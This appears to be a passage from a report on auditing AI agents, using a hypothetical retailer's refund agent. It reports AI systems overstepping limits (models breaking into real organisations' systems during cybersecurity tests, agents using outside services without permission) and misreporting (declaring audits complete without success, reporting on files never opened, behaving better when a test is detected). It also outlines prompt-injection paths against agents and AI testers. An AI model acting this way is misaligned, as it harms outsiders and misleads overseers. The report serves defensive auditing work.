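None of these levels gives the auditor access to the internals of the model, which the retailer rents. Casper and colleagues explain that access to the weights allows stronger attacks, because an auditor can calculate which changes to the input bring the model closer to failing. Without the weights, the auditor can develop attacks on a freely available model and try them on the rented one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on leading closed models were developed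 this way.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, partly because black-box tests show how the system would behave in practice. The two papers are compatible. The refund code may contain a £200 limit while the live system runs an older version without it, so an auditor who has read the code should still test the live system by sending the e-mails.

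Companies object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their analyses through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Contracts can bind auditors to confidentiality, and the law can require them to avoid conflicts of interest, as US law does in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that developers regularly hire each other's researchers, so employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors. But they admit that designing an interface that is both secure and flexible enough is an unsolved research problem.

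The retailer has an easier task, since it can show auditors its code on a computer in its own office and fill the test copy with invented customer records. It should protect the audit report just as carefully, because the report may explain how to steal from the retailer.

### The refund agent's scope on one page

The retailer's scope might look like this, with the details invented:

| Item | Agreed scope |
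|---|---|
| System | Named versions of the model, instructions, tools and payment software |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Data it can read | All orders, customer names and addresses; earlier conversations |
| Untrusted text | E-mails, attachments, delivery notes, stored text from earlier conversations |
| Actions | Reply to customers; refund up to £200 without approval |
| Path 1 | Hidden instructions in an e-mail lead the model to request a refund that the policy forbids |
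| Criterion 1 | Fewer than 1 attack e-mail in 100 leads to a forbidden refund |
| Path 2 | A customer quotes someone else's order number, and the reply reveals that person's address |
| Criterion 2 | The order search never returns an order from outside the sender's customer account |
| Path 3 | A delivery note falsely states that earlier refunds failed, and the agent refunds the same order repeatedly |
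| Criterion 3 | The payment software rejects any refund that would take an order's total refunds above the price paid |
| Access | White-box for the retailer's software, black-box for the rented model |
| Assumptions | The rented model is sound; sender addresses are genuine |
| Excluded | The retailer's other agents |

The assumption about sender addresses matters because an attacker who can forge one could pass the account check in the second criterion and still receive another customer's address. The retailer has to test its e-mail checks separately or include them in the audit's scope.

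Only the first criterion depends on how the model responds, so testing it takes many e-mails and leaves some uncertainty. The auditor can test the other two by sending requests directly to the order search and the payment software with the model switched off.

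## Penetration testing the software around the model

Testing the order search and payment software with the model switched off is ordinary penetration testing, which security firms have sold for decades. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) distinguishes this mostly manual work from vulnerability assessment, which is usually automated and does not exploit the weaknesses it finds. Testers can examine the refund agent's tools and passwords much as they would any web shop's. The usual ways of proving, grading and retesting a weakness work less well when an attack passes through the model.

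### From permission to proof

The client and the tester first sign rules of engagement, which name the systems, the dates, the permitted methods and a person who can stop the test. For an agent, the rules also have to cover what the agent does in response to the tester. If a test message makes the refund agent e-mail a real customer, the tester has caused that e-mail without accessing the mail server.

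The retailer can't authorise everything either, because the model runs on the model developer's computers. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Security*, a study of AI-driven testing tools, that scanning infrastructure the client doesn't fully own can count as unauthorised access even when the client commissioned the test.

The tester then does reconnaissance, mapping the computers and programs she can reach. A network scan would show her the retailer's mail server and payment software, but she needs the scope document and the configuration to learn which tools the model can request and which passwords those tools use. Scanners can also miss everything behind a login. Noumi and colleagues found that the common open-source ones need a person to log in first. A scanner with the wrong login settings keeps sending requests that look normal, but it reaches only the public pages.

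Most of the exploitation stage would be familiar from testing other software. The tester checks whether the refund tool's password also opens the payroll system. She calls the order search without logging in and requests a negative refund. She sends two refund requests at once, in case the payment software checks both before it records either. If the agent opens attachments in an isolated area, she tries to reach the rest of the network from there. Apart from the simultaneous requests, which depend on timing, each of these attacks should give the same result every time. Research tools such as AGENTLENS automate part of the search for vulnerabilities.

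One recorded success is enough to prove a flaw of this kind. For an attack that passes through the model, the tester has to report how many attempts she made and how many succeeded, with the traces and the exact version of every component. She should also report separately what she did with the model switched off. If the refund tool pays out on someone else's order number in that test, the tool is unsafe, but she hasn't shown that a customer's e-mail can lead the model to make that request.

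### Grading and retesting

Testers usually grade their findings on a common scale such as CVSS, which scores flaws in ordinary software. A fixed score suits an agent badly, because the damage depends on how often the attack works and on what the agent's tools allow, which can change. Suppose the retailer's agent pays a £200 refund in response to one in every 50 e-mails containing a hidden instruction. Even at that 2% success rate, an attacker could send 500 e-mails for almost nothing and collect about £2,000. If the retailer later raised the refund limit to £1,000, the same weakness would cost it five times as much.

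Noumi and colleagues recommend a draft scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safety restrictions. The scale rates each jailbreak by how much new capability it gives an attacker, how broadly it works, and how easy it is to use and discover. This helps to compare jailbreaks, but it wouldn't measure how much money the retailer could lose.

After the repairs, the tester repeats the attacks that worked. If an attack through the model used to succeed one time in ten, a single failure now means little. She would need 29 failures in a row before the chance of seeing them from an unrepaired agent fell below 5%. Even then, the attack may be failing because the model's developer changed a safety filter, and it might work again after the next change. The retest report should therefore state whether the model version stayed the same.

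### What a test costs

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that most penetration tests last one to two weeks and that US penetration testers earn an average of $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. Two weeks of one person's work therefore costs about $4,800 in wages. A client pays more, to cover the firm's overheads and profit. For comparison, each professional in the study received a flat $2,000 for about ten hours of work, or $200 an hour.

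At those two rates, testing each of the retailer's 400 agents separately for a week would cost between about $1 million and $3.2 million, and would take one tester nearly eight years, working every week. The retailer can reduce both considerably if its agents share tools, because a single test of the payment software covers every agent that uses it. It can't reuse tests in this way for attacks that pass through the model, because each agent has its own instructions.

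### How AI-run testers work

Software can also do some of the testing. Older automated tools combined scanner results with databases of known flaws to work out likely routes into a network. Dev and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, explain that these tools depended on rules written by experts and worked poorly on systems the experts had not anticipated. An AI-run tester uses a language model to choose each command based on the last result, so it is itself an agent and has the same weaknesses as the agents it examines.

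Some AI-run testers use one model session for the whole job, while others divide it among several agents. Division helps because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. Noumi and colleagues give the example of a model that can hold 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), with 12,000 taken up by instructions. If each phase of the test adds 28,000 tokens, the seventh phase pushes out the record of the first. Their own product, Inspectra, once produced a report that described files it had never opened, because the model no longer held the evidence from earlier phases. If each phase instead passes on only a 1,500-token summary, the model has room for 125 phases. These limits are calculated, and models may start to overlook material well before they run out of room.

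### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS, an AI-run tester in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models. Up to eight of these worked at once during the study. A separate component checks whether each reported weakness is relevant and reproducible. The researchers compared ARTEMIS with ten professionals and six existing AI set-ups on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each tester received a student-level account. The professionals worked for about ten hours each, and the researchers counted only what ARTEMIS found in its first ten hours.

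The score rewarded serious weaknesses and technically difficult attacks, and penalised testers who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it. The table shows five of the 15 results.

| Tester | Reported | Valid | Score | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | About $60 in wages |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 in model charges |
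| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 in model charges |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | Not given |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | About $60 in wages |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models came second overall and cost about as much per hour as a professional earns. The study's summary reports that result alongside the cost of a cheaper version, $18 an hour. The cheaper version came seventh, and five of its 11 reports were false.

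The model charges also leave out human work. Somebody has to check each report, and the AI testers made more false ones than the professionals, who had only two invalid reports out of 71. If checking a report takes an hour at $60, a valid finding costs about $140 from either version of ARTEMIS and about $150 from the professionals. A member of the research team also watched every AI run and could stop it. Paying that person $60 an hour would raise the cost of a valid finding to more than $200 for both versions. ARTEMIS's price advantage therefore depends on how much supervision the client will give up.

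ARTEMIS and the professionals missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious one in a remote-control program whose graphical interface ARTEMIS struggled to operate. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because modern browsers wouldn't open it. In another case, ARTEMIS reported a failed login as successful because it misread the web server's standard "OK" response. In a follow-up trial, the GPT-5 version received hints about four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each of them at least once, which suggests that it could carry out the attacks but needed help finding where to try them.

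The professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, but nobody found more than 13. Most of the weaknesses were each found by only one or two people. A client who hires one tester for ten hours should therefore expect that tester, human or AI, to miss most of the weaknesses in a network this large.

The comparison covered only ten hours, much less than a normal test, and the sample was too small for statistical conclusions. The university's IT staff knew about the study and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The target was also a conventional network, so the results apply to the passwords and servers around the refund agent but provide little evidence about attacks through its model.

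The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* lists several developments from 2026. XBOW, which sells an AI-run tester, reported a success rate of up to 84.62% on its own benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a general-purpose model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Amazon began selling an AI-run penetration testing service in March. None of these repeats the study's comparison with professionals on a live network, so they don't show how many false reports a newer model would make there.

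### Where AI-run tests go wrong

Noumi and colleagues assessed ten security tools for use without human supervision and recorded the failures they encountered while building Inspectra. Inspectra is their product, so they are promoting their approach as well as describing it, but they list the parts they have not finished.

Some testing failures make a system look secure. One of Inspectra's agents occasionally finished without writing its results, and the next stage then skipped a whole class of weaknesses. A reader of the report would have seen no findings and assumed the system was sound. Some tools likewise record an attack as unsuccessful when they can't determine whether it worked. The remedy is to have ordinary software check for missing results and mark them as untested.

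Tests can also run indefinitely. One Inspectra scan that normally took less than an hour ran for six because nobody had set a time limit on one tool. Noumi and colleagues calculate the best limit as αv/c, where v is the value of a finished run, c is the cost per minute, and α describes how quickly long runs become rare. They assume a pattern of running times in which a few runs last extremely long, and a run that has lasted t minutes has a chance of about α/t of finishing in the next minute. Another minute is therefore worth its cost while (α/t) × v exceeds c. If a finished run is worth 60 minutes of running costs and α is 0.5, the tool should stop after 30 minutes.

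Repeated tests can give different results. Two customers scanned unchanged code again and got a different number of findings. A small variation in each decision is enough to cause this. If a tester makes 100 decisions and repeats each one 99% of the time, it will follow the same route only 37% of the time. After a repair, the retailer should replay the recorded attack, because a new scan that doesn't report the weakness may have taken another route.

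The company that supplies the testing model can also interrupt the work. Part of Inspectra began refusing authorised tasks it had performed the week before, because the supplier had changed its safety filter. Noumi and colleagues advise running a set of known requests before each test, so that nobody mistakes the model's refusals for evidence that the target is secure. They also describe an 18-day suspension of a model in 2026. A suspension of that length would leave a firm with a single supplier unable to test for about 5% of the year. With a second supplier, this would fall to about 0.24% of the year if the interruptions were independent, but one government order could affect both suppliers.

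A more dangerous failure occurs when an attacker takes control of the tester through the system it is testing. An AI-run tester reads web pages, files and database records that an attacker may have written. For example, a delivery note in the retailer's database could contain an instruction to test another company's server as well. Dev and Nath sort the risks to these testers into six categories, according to what an attacker corrupts: the model's original training data, its later fine-tuning, the text it reads during a test, its memory and reference documents, the messages between the tester's agents, or its use of tools. Developers designed chatbot guardrails for trusted inputs, human supervision and text-only output, but an AI-run tester reads hostile input and turns its output into commands.

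*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers and concludes that researchers have built security agents that can act, but not yet ones with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. Noumi and colleagues propose enforcing the boundary outside the model, using ordinary software that compares each command's target with the list of authorised systems before the command runs and blocks it if there is no match. The software would then block an attack on another company even if a hijacked model issues the command. Writing "only test the authorised host" in the model's instructions gives no more protection than writing the £200 limit there. The software check can still fail if it doesn't identify every target that a command could affect. For example, a command aimed at the retailer's mail server can still send a message to an outsider.

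### When a test reaches real organisations

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents were separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that all three companies had used test environments from Irregular, which evaluates models for AI developers. An Irregular spokesperson attributed the incidents to the same fault in the environment and declined to say whether other clients were affected.

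Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the fault to a misunderstanding. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that a fictional target company's name matched a real web domain. Irregular had checked the name when it designed the test but did not find the match.

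Closing the connection would have prevented these incidents, and somebody should have confirmed before each test that it was closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices the company now asks of outside testers. The test environment should have no outside connection except to the model itself, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the environment. Before the main test, the model should try to escape from the environment under close supervision and without internet access. The testers should also confirm that the task is possible, because a model that can't reach its assigned target often looks for another way to finish. Irregular intends to recheck names before each run, since people register new domains all the time.

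Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but a model that believes it has no access may mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

Some tests need internet access. OpenAI (2026) describes a separate case in which AISI connected a test to the internet so that agents could download tools. The instructions named the systems that the agents could attack but did not say how they were allowed to use the connection, and some agents used outside accounts and services without permission. The test began on 25 July. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, so earlier detection would have made the most difference. Anthropic wants an automated monitor that checks agents'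 activity against the test's scope, ends any run that goes outside it and alerts a person.

Such a monitor is difficult to build because the permitted activity also looks like an attack. According to Irregular, existing monitoring tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions, while the real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations. Reading a sample of records afterwards would probably not help. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, and a random check of 1,000 runs would have missed all six about 96% of the time.

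Testers can't rely on the model to stop either. In these incidents, one model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but an older one continued. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. By the end of August, it described them as both.

The retailer's penetration test needs similar precautions, even though its agent only handles refunds. The test copy should connect to a dummy payment service and deliver mail only to accounts that the tester controls. An invented email address may belong to a real person, so the test data should use domains reserved for testing. If the tester is an AI agent, a firewall should block its access to everything except the test copy and the model it runs on. The rules of engagement should also specify who will notify any outsider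 the test harms, and how quickly. Before the first attack, a person should try to send a message and a payment out of the test copy to confirm that neither gets through.

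## Automated auditing of agent code and add-ons

Penetration testers attack a running system and can try only what they have time for. An auditor with white-box access can also use software to search the agent's code. Code scanners read the files and flag suspicious lines without running anything, often within seconds. Path-tracing systems look for a route from text that an outsider controls to a dangerous operation, then attack a running copy to test whether the route works. Tracing takes longer, but it produces validated findings, while someone still has to check a scanner's flags.

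### Reading code without running it

Suppose the refund agent's order search builds its database command by pasting in whatever order number the model supplies. The search is then open to SQL injection, because the model could copy a database command written by a customer into the tool call in place of an order number.

*Agent Audit* describes a scanner that finds flaws of this kind. The scanner recognises the functions that a model can request, because programmers mark them in one of about a dozen ways. It labels each function's inputs as tainted, meaning that an outsider may have influenced them, and follows the tainted values from variable to variable. It also notes any protective step, such as code that passes the order number to the database strictly as data. If a tainted value can reach a database query or a system command, the scanner reports a finding. Separate checks search the configuration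 files for exposed passwords and excessive permissions.

Each finding starts with a confidence score of 0.90 inside a tool and 0.55 elsewhere. A protective step multiplies the score by 0.20, and the scanner hides anything below 0.30. One such step therefore hides a finding in a tool (0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18) unless another adjustment raises the score. This reduction makes sense for code that keeps data and commands apart, but the scanner also counts a type check as protection, and a malicious order number can pass that check because it is text, like a genuine one.

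The scanner found 40 of 42 flaws in a benchmark of 22 samples and raised 6 false alarms. It checked about 22,000 lines of code in under a second, so a company could run it after every change. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 of the flaws respectively, with no false alarms. However, the same team wrote both the benchmark and the scanner that found 40 flaws. That scanner also follows data only within a single function, so it could miss the flaw if the order search passed the number to a second function that built the database command.

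Lv and colleagues tested the scanner on two open-source programs that its developers had not chosen. In Langflow, a program for building agents, none of its findings were correct, and it had mistaken dummy keys in test files for leaked passwords. In Aider, a coding agent, three findings were correct, among many false alarms. Lv and colleagues checked all the tools' findings by hand, but they had an interest in the result because they were comparing the scanner with their own system, AGENTLENS.

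### How AGENTLENS traces and triggers a path

AGENTLENS first maps the agent as a graph, which Lv and colleagues call an audit knowledge graph. The nodes are components, such as the model's interface, a tool or a memory store, and the links show which component calls another or passes data to it. AGENTLENS then attaches suspected weaknesses to the components. These come from public databases of software flaws and from a coding agent that searches the program using instructions based on OWASP's ten categories. Finally, it attaches the guardrails, written as rules that an attack would have to satisfy or evade.

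A map of the refund agent would link the inbox to the model, the model to the refund tool and the refund tool to the payment software. It might list "accepts any order number" as a weakness of the refund tool, and it would list the £200 limit as a guardrail on the payment software.

AGENTLENS searches this map for paths from an entry point to a security-critical operation. It removes duplicates and can rank the remaining paths as 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length, with each quantity scaled to a maximum of 1. Longer paths rank lower because every extra component is another place where the attack can fail. The ranking matters only if the auditor can't test every path, and Lv and colleagues tested them all in their study.

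For each path, a language model writes an attack and a conversation of up to five messages to deliver it. A conversation is needed because an agent may reach the dangerous operation only partway through a task. AGENTLENS checks the result against conditions the researchers set in advance for each type of flaw, and security experts then review the findings.

Lv and colleagues applied the system to five open-source coding agents with between 38,000 and 386,000 lines of code. It marked 535 components as potentially weak. These led to 70 candidate paths, 44 of which produced validated vulnerabilities. One agent, Goose, had 303 of the marked components but only 12 paths, so the amount of suspicious code is a poor measure of how many ways an attacker could get in. The process took about 40 minutes per agent, apparently excluding the experts' review. Twelve of the vulnerabilities now have CVE numbers,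 which identify them in a public catalogue of software flaws.

The comparison on Langflow and Aider also included AgentFuzz, an earlier system that traces routes to dangerous operations but attacks with a single message. The table shows the validated vulnerabilities each tool found.

| Program | AGENTLENS | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

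AgentFuzz listed 171 routes through Aider's code to 44 dangerous operations. After the researchers removed routes outside Aider's normal work, AgentFuzz wrote 30 opening messages, none of which reached its target. Finding a route in the code is evidently not enough to steer an agent along it.

The map also seems to matter more than the language model that uses it. On 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, AGENTLENS found 15 and raised no false alarms. The same model working alone found none in one run and two in each of two others. These flaws may have been in the model's training data, but that evidently didn't help it much.

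A validated finding may still depend on what the simulated user did. In one test on Aider, a project's README file presented a cloud service's sensitive internal address as documentation. Aider asked the user to confirm, then requested the address without checking where it led. But the simulated user had explicitly asked Aider to fetch it. The test shows that Aider lacks a check, but it doesn't settle whether a malicious README could do the damage alone. An auditor should therefore record who would have to send each message. Customers write the messages to the refund agent, so a customer could hold a similar conversation without help from the retailer's staff.

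### AgentXploit and its outside verifier

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu et al., 2026) divides the work between two AI agents. An analyser reads the code, keeps a queue of questions to investigate and stores its evidence in a file so that it doesn't depend on the model's limited context window. For each candidate attack path, it records the entry point, the dangerous operation, the relevant lines of code and the conditions an attack would need. An exploiter then uses these records to attack an isolated copy of the target through the interface an outsider would have. If an attempt fails, the exploiter revises the attack based on the target's response.

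An external verifier, rather than either agent, decides whether an attack worked. The verifier is ordinary software that checks for the specified harm, for example by looking for a change in a database or a request to an outside server. ARTEMIS's mistaken report of a successful login shows why this separation is useful.

The tests included a flaw in AutoGPT, an early open-source agent. One of its functions takes a web address from the model, adds the owner's GitHub username and key to it, and copies code from that address. The function checks that the connection is encrypted but not who runs the server, so an attacker who gets the model to supply his server's address receives the key. OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened the file containing this function, moved on to a file about generating images and never reported the problem. The analyser followed the key from the configuration to the outgoing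 connection and recorded each step.

Liang and colleagues tested AgentXploit and Codex, both running GPT-5.1-Codex, on 72 publicly known vulnerabilities they collected from 12 open-source agent projects. Each system received the code and a running copy but no description of the flaw, whereas many tests of prompt injection, including the AgentDojo benchmark, tell the attacker where to place the injected text. Averaged over three runs, AgentXploit found and exploited 59.3% of the vulnerabilities. Codex found and exploited 38.4% with its default limit on model use and 46.3% with the same limit as AgentXploit. Newer models might well do better.

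Finding the path was harder than exploiting it. The exploiter succeeded 88.0% of the time when Liang and colleagues gave it a description of the flaw, but the analyser found only 71.8% of the paths unaided. In the run they examined in detail, 20 of the 29 failures occurred during discovery.

In 92 of its 216 default runs, Codex declared the work complete without having succeeded, and 88 of those runs had budget left. The message "audit complete" can therefore mislead readers, because it may mean only that the model stopped looking. An audit report should state whether the search ended because it had covered every listed path, used up its budget or hit an error, or whether the model simply stopped.

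### What a clean report means

AgentXploit's success rate gives a rough idea of how much to trust a clean report. Suppose a tool finds each flaw with probability 0.593, independently of the others. If the refund agent has three flaws, the tool has a 0.593³, or about 21%, chance of finding all of them and about a 79% chance of missing at least one.

| Flaws present | Tool finds all | Tool misses at least one | Tool finds none |
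|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 21% | 79% | 7% |
| 5 | 7% | 93% | 1% |

On these assumptions, a badly flawed agent rarely gets a clean report. The report is much more likely to list some of the agent's flaws, and the retailer might fix those and believe the work is finished.

The chance that an agent with a clean report is flawed also depends on how common flaws are among the agents tested. If 100 of 200 agents had one flaw each and the rest had none, the tool would give clean reports to about 41 of the flawed agents and, if it raised no false alarms, to all 100 sound ones. About 29% of the agents with clean reports would then be flawed. A clean report would therefore lower the retailer's estimate of the chance that its agent is flawed from 50% to 29%, which is useful but far from proof.

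The assumption of independence is doubtful because some programs are easier to search than others. In the run that Liang and colleagues broke down by project, AgentXploit succeeded on 86.4% of the vulnerabilities in the GPT_Academic project and 48.0% of those in the other projects. Flaws in the same system may therefore tend to be missed together. In the extreme case, where the tool finds either all three flaws or none, the chance of missing at least one falls from 79% to 41%. But the chance that it finds none and gives a clean report rises from 7% to 41%. That error is more dangerous because it leaves the retailer with no reason to keep looking.

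Running the same tool again may not help much either. Three runs would find any given flaw 93% of the time if they were independent, but a test by Liang and colleagues suggests they are not. The researchers ran the analyser on 20 vulnerabilities, three times on the original code and three times on a version with new names, no comments and relocated files. Across the 60 pairs of runs, it missed 17 paths in the original code and 19 in the altered code. Both runs missed the path in 15 pairs, compared with about 5 expected if the misses were unrelated. A different tool or a human tester would probably add more than a second run, as the different weaknesses of ARTEMIS and the professionals also suggest.

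The 0.593 figure may be wrong for the retailer, since it comes from flaws that people had already found and published. The retailer could estimate a rate for its own code by planting several flaws in a test copy and counting how many the tool finds. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, which is hard for kinds of flaw that nobody has noticed yet.

### Scans of skills and tool servers

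Agents also use code and instructions written by outsiders. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that provides tools to agents through a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. If the retailer's staff installed a skill for translating complaints, the skill's text would become part of the refund agent's instructions, and its scripts could use whatever access the agent had.

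Researchers have published several large scans of these add-ons. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cover skills. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers the public registry of MCP servers.

| Scan | Add-ons | Share flagged | Checked by hand |
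|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills | 26.1%; 5.2% at high severity | 200 skills, to measure accuracy |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 skills collected; each scanner covered a part | 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner | 18 projects containing flagged skills |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills | About 5% as possible threats | 140 unflagged skills; review of flagged ones unfinished |
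| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | 15.2%; 11.1% at high severity | 294 flags and 120 unflagged files |

The scans flag different shares partly because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues count careless code as well as malicious code, so their 26.1% can include a skill just because it doesn't specify the exact version of an outside component. Pandey and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Metano Labs, count only signs of malicious intent as threats.

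Scanners also give different results for the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33, so the problems a company finds would depend heavily on which scanner it picked.

A skill can be risky without being malicious. Pandey and colleagues found that seven in ten skills could do something consequential, such as running commands or reading files. A skill's developer can list the tools it uses, but the list doesn't restrict anything, and only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers had one. Of those lists, 59% understated what the skill could do. An auditor listing an agent's permissions therefore has to read each skill's files as well as its description.

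### How many flags are real

Hand checks are rare because they are slow. Liu and colleagues spent two person-months labelling 500 skills, or about 12 per working day. On the 200 they set aside to test their scanner, 86.7% of its flags were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the skills people had labelled vulnerable. The false flags and missed skills nearly cancel out, so the corrected share of vulnerable skills would be about 27% if the 200 were typical.

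Holzbauer and colleagues obtained a much lower figure for malicious skills by comparing each skill with the surrounding software project. They used a language model to do this for 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged. For example, a skill that reads passwords looks alarming by itself but is normal inside a password manager. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. Two reviewers then examined 18 projects and judged them all benign.

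This is good evidence that most of the flags were false alarms, but it doesn't show that 99.5% of the flagged skills are safe. If 15% of the projects were malicious, a sample of 18 would contain no malicious ones about one time in twenty. The comparison also covered at most three other files from each project, and only 100 lines of each, to save money, so an attacker could hide the harmful code elsewhere.

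Running suspicious skills gives firmer evidence. Pandey and colleagues describe an earlier study that collected 98,380 skills, ran the 4,287 that looked suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 27 of those it ran. The study didn't run the rest, so it doesn't show how many malicious skills looked harmless. Pandey and colleagues checked for such misses by their own scanner. Reviewers read their 140 unflagged skills in full and found no missed threats, which suggests that the scanner misses threats in at most about 2% of the skills it passes.

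For MCP servers, Kraishan checked 42 flags in each of seven categories and judged 56% of them correct. Accuracy ranged from 93% for components without a fixed version to 17% for command injection, in which an attacker's text runs as a system command. A pattern-matching scanner can easily detect a missing version number, but it can't easily determine whether a piece of text ever reaches the command line. Correcting for false alarms lowered the share of servers with a high-severity flaw from 11.1% to about 7.6%. One person made all these judgements, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

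Pattern matching is least reliable for command injection, which is a serious limitation because command injection is one of the most common kinds of confirmed flaw. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 CVE records and confirmed that 24 concerned MCP. Most of the 24 involved command injection, remote code execution or path traversal, in which a program opens files outside its permitted folder.

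Kraishan suggests letting the accurate rules block a release automatically, and confirming other flags by tracing the data before a person sees them. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) shows that tracing can work at scale. Its system searched 39,884 code repositories for MCP servers and found 67 servers with previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which received CVE numbers. That is a tiny share, but a company can start repairing a confirmed flaw without first checking that it is real.

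### When the scanned code changes

An accurate scan can still describe code that an agent no longer uses. Among 8,900 MCP servers with more than one version, Kraishan found that 51% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 370 cases, the server kept its name but its address moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but users cannot tell from the registry whether a move was routine or a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of changes to the tool descriptions that the model reads.

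Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. Between measurements, 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days. Padilla tested 414 of the servers while they were running and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities.

Skills have a related weakness when a marketplace links to an author's files instead of storing a copy. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories. An attacker could have registered the old names and supplied new files to anyone who installed the skills.

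The retailer can reduce this risk by storing its own copy of each approved add-on and rescanning before any update. That doesn't work for an MCP server on a supplier's computers, because the supplier can change the program without changing anything the retailer holds. Choosing popular add-ons doesn't replace these checks, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's popularity and its number of findings.

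### From open-source projects to company agents

All these code scanners and path tracers need source code, and Kraishan had to leave out a third of the registered servers because he couldn't obtain theirs. The retailer has the code for its own refund agent, but if it builds another agent on a vendor's platform, the vendor may keep much of the code private. The auditor should list those parts as unexamined.

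The published success rates may not carry over to company agents, even when the code is available. Lv and colleagues caution that their results come mainly from coding agents. A coding agent's dangerous operations are easy to recognise, since running a command or overwriting a file is risky in almost any program. The refund agent's most dangerous operation is paying a refund, which is also its routine job. A standard list of dangerous functions wouldn't include it, and no general tool could detect that a second refund for the same kettle breaks the retailer's policy.

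The auditor would have to add the refund tool to the list of critical operations and write a verifier for it. For the scope's third criterion, the verifier could check the dummy payment service for any order whose total refunds exceed the price paid. To do this, the auditor would need to understand the business as well as the software.

A company agent can also be harder to run in isolation. Liang and colleagues included only vulnerabilities they could reproduce without proprietary systems, but the refund agent depends on the retailer's own order database and payment software. Building realistic substitutes could take much longer than the 40-minute AGENTLENS audit itself. The agent's programming language also matters, because Agent Audit mainly analyses Python and runs only a simpler text search on JavaScript.

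Some of the results should transfer, because companies often build agents from open-source parts. Eight of the 72 vulnerabilities in the benchmark came from LangChain, a common framework. If the retailer used LangChain, findings about it would apply directly to the retailer's agent.

A successful attack by one of these systems doesn't show whether the agent meets the retailer's first criterion, that fewer than 1 attack e-mail in 100 produces a forbidden refund. The exploiter may revise its message many times, and the verifier needs only one success to confirm that a path exists. The auditor still has to measure how often attack e-mails succeed.

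## Red-teaming the agent's behaviour

The share of attack e-mails that succeed against the refund agent depends on who writes them, what the attackers know about the defences and how often they can try. In published tests, the same defence has stopped up to 99% of one set of attacks and fewer than 5% of another. A red team therefore has to choose its attackers as carefully as its target. It also has to run tests with no attacker, because an agent can cause harm on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

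### Setting up a test

The red team first defines the harmful outcome so that ordinary software can check for it. For the scope's first criterion, the outcome could be any refund in the dummy payment service for an order that the retailer's policy excludes. The team then builds a task that the agent might receive on a normal day. The test mailbox should hold ordinary complaints as well as the attack, and the orders should be believable, because a model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in real use.

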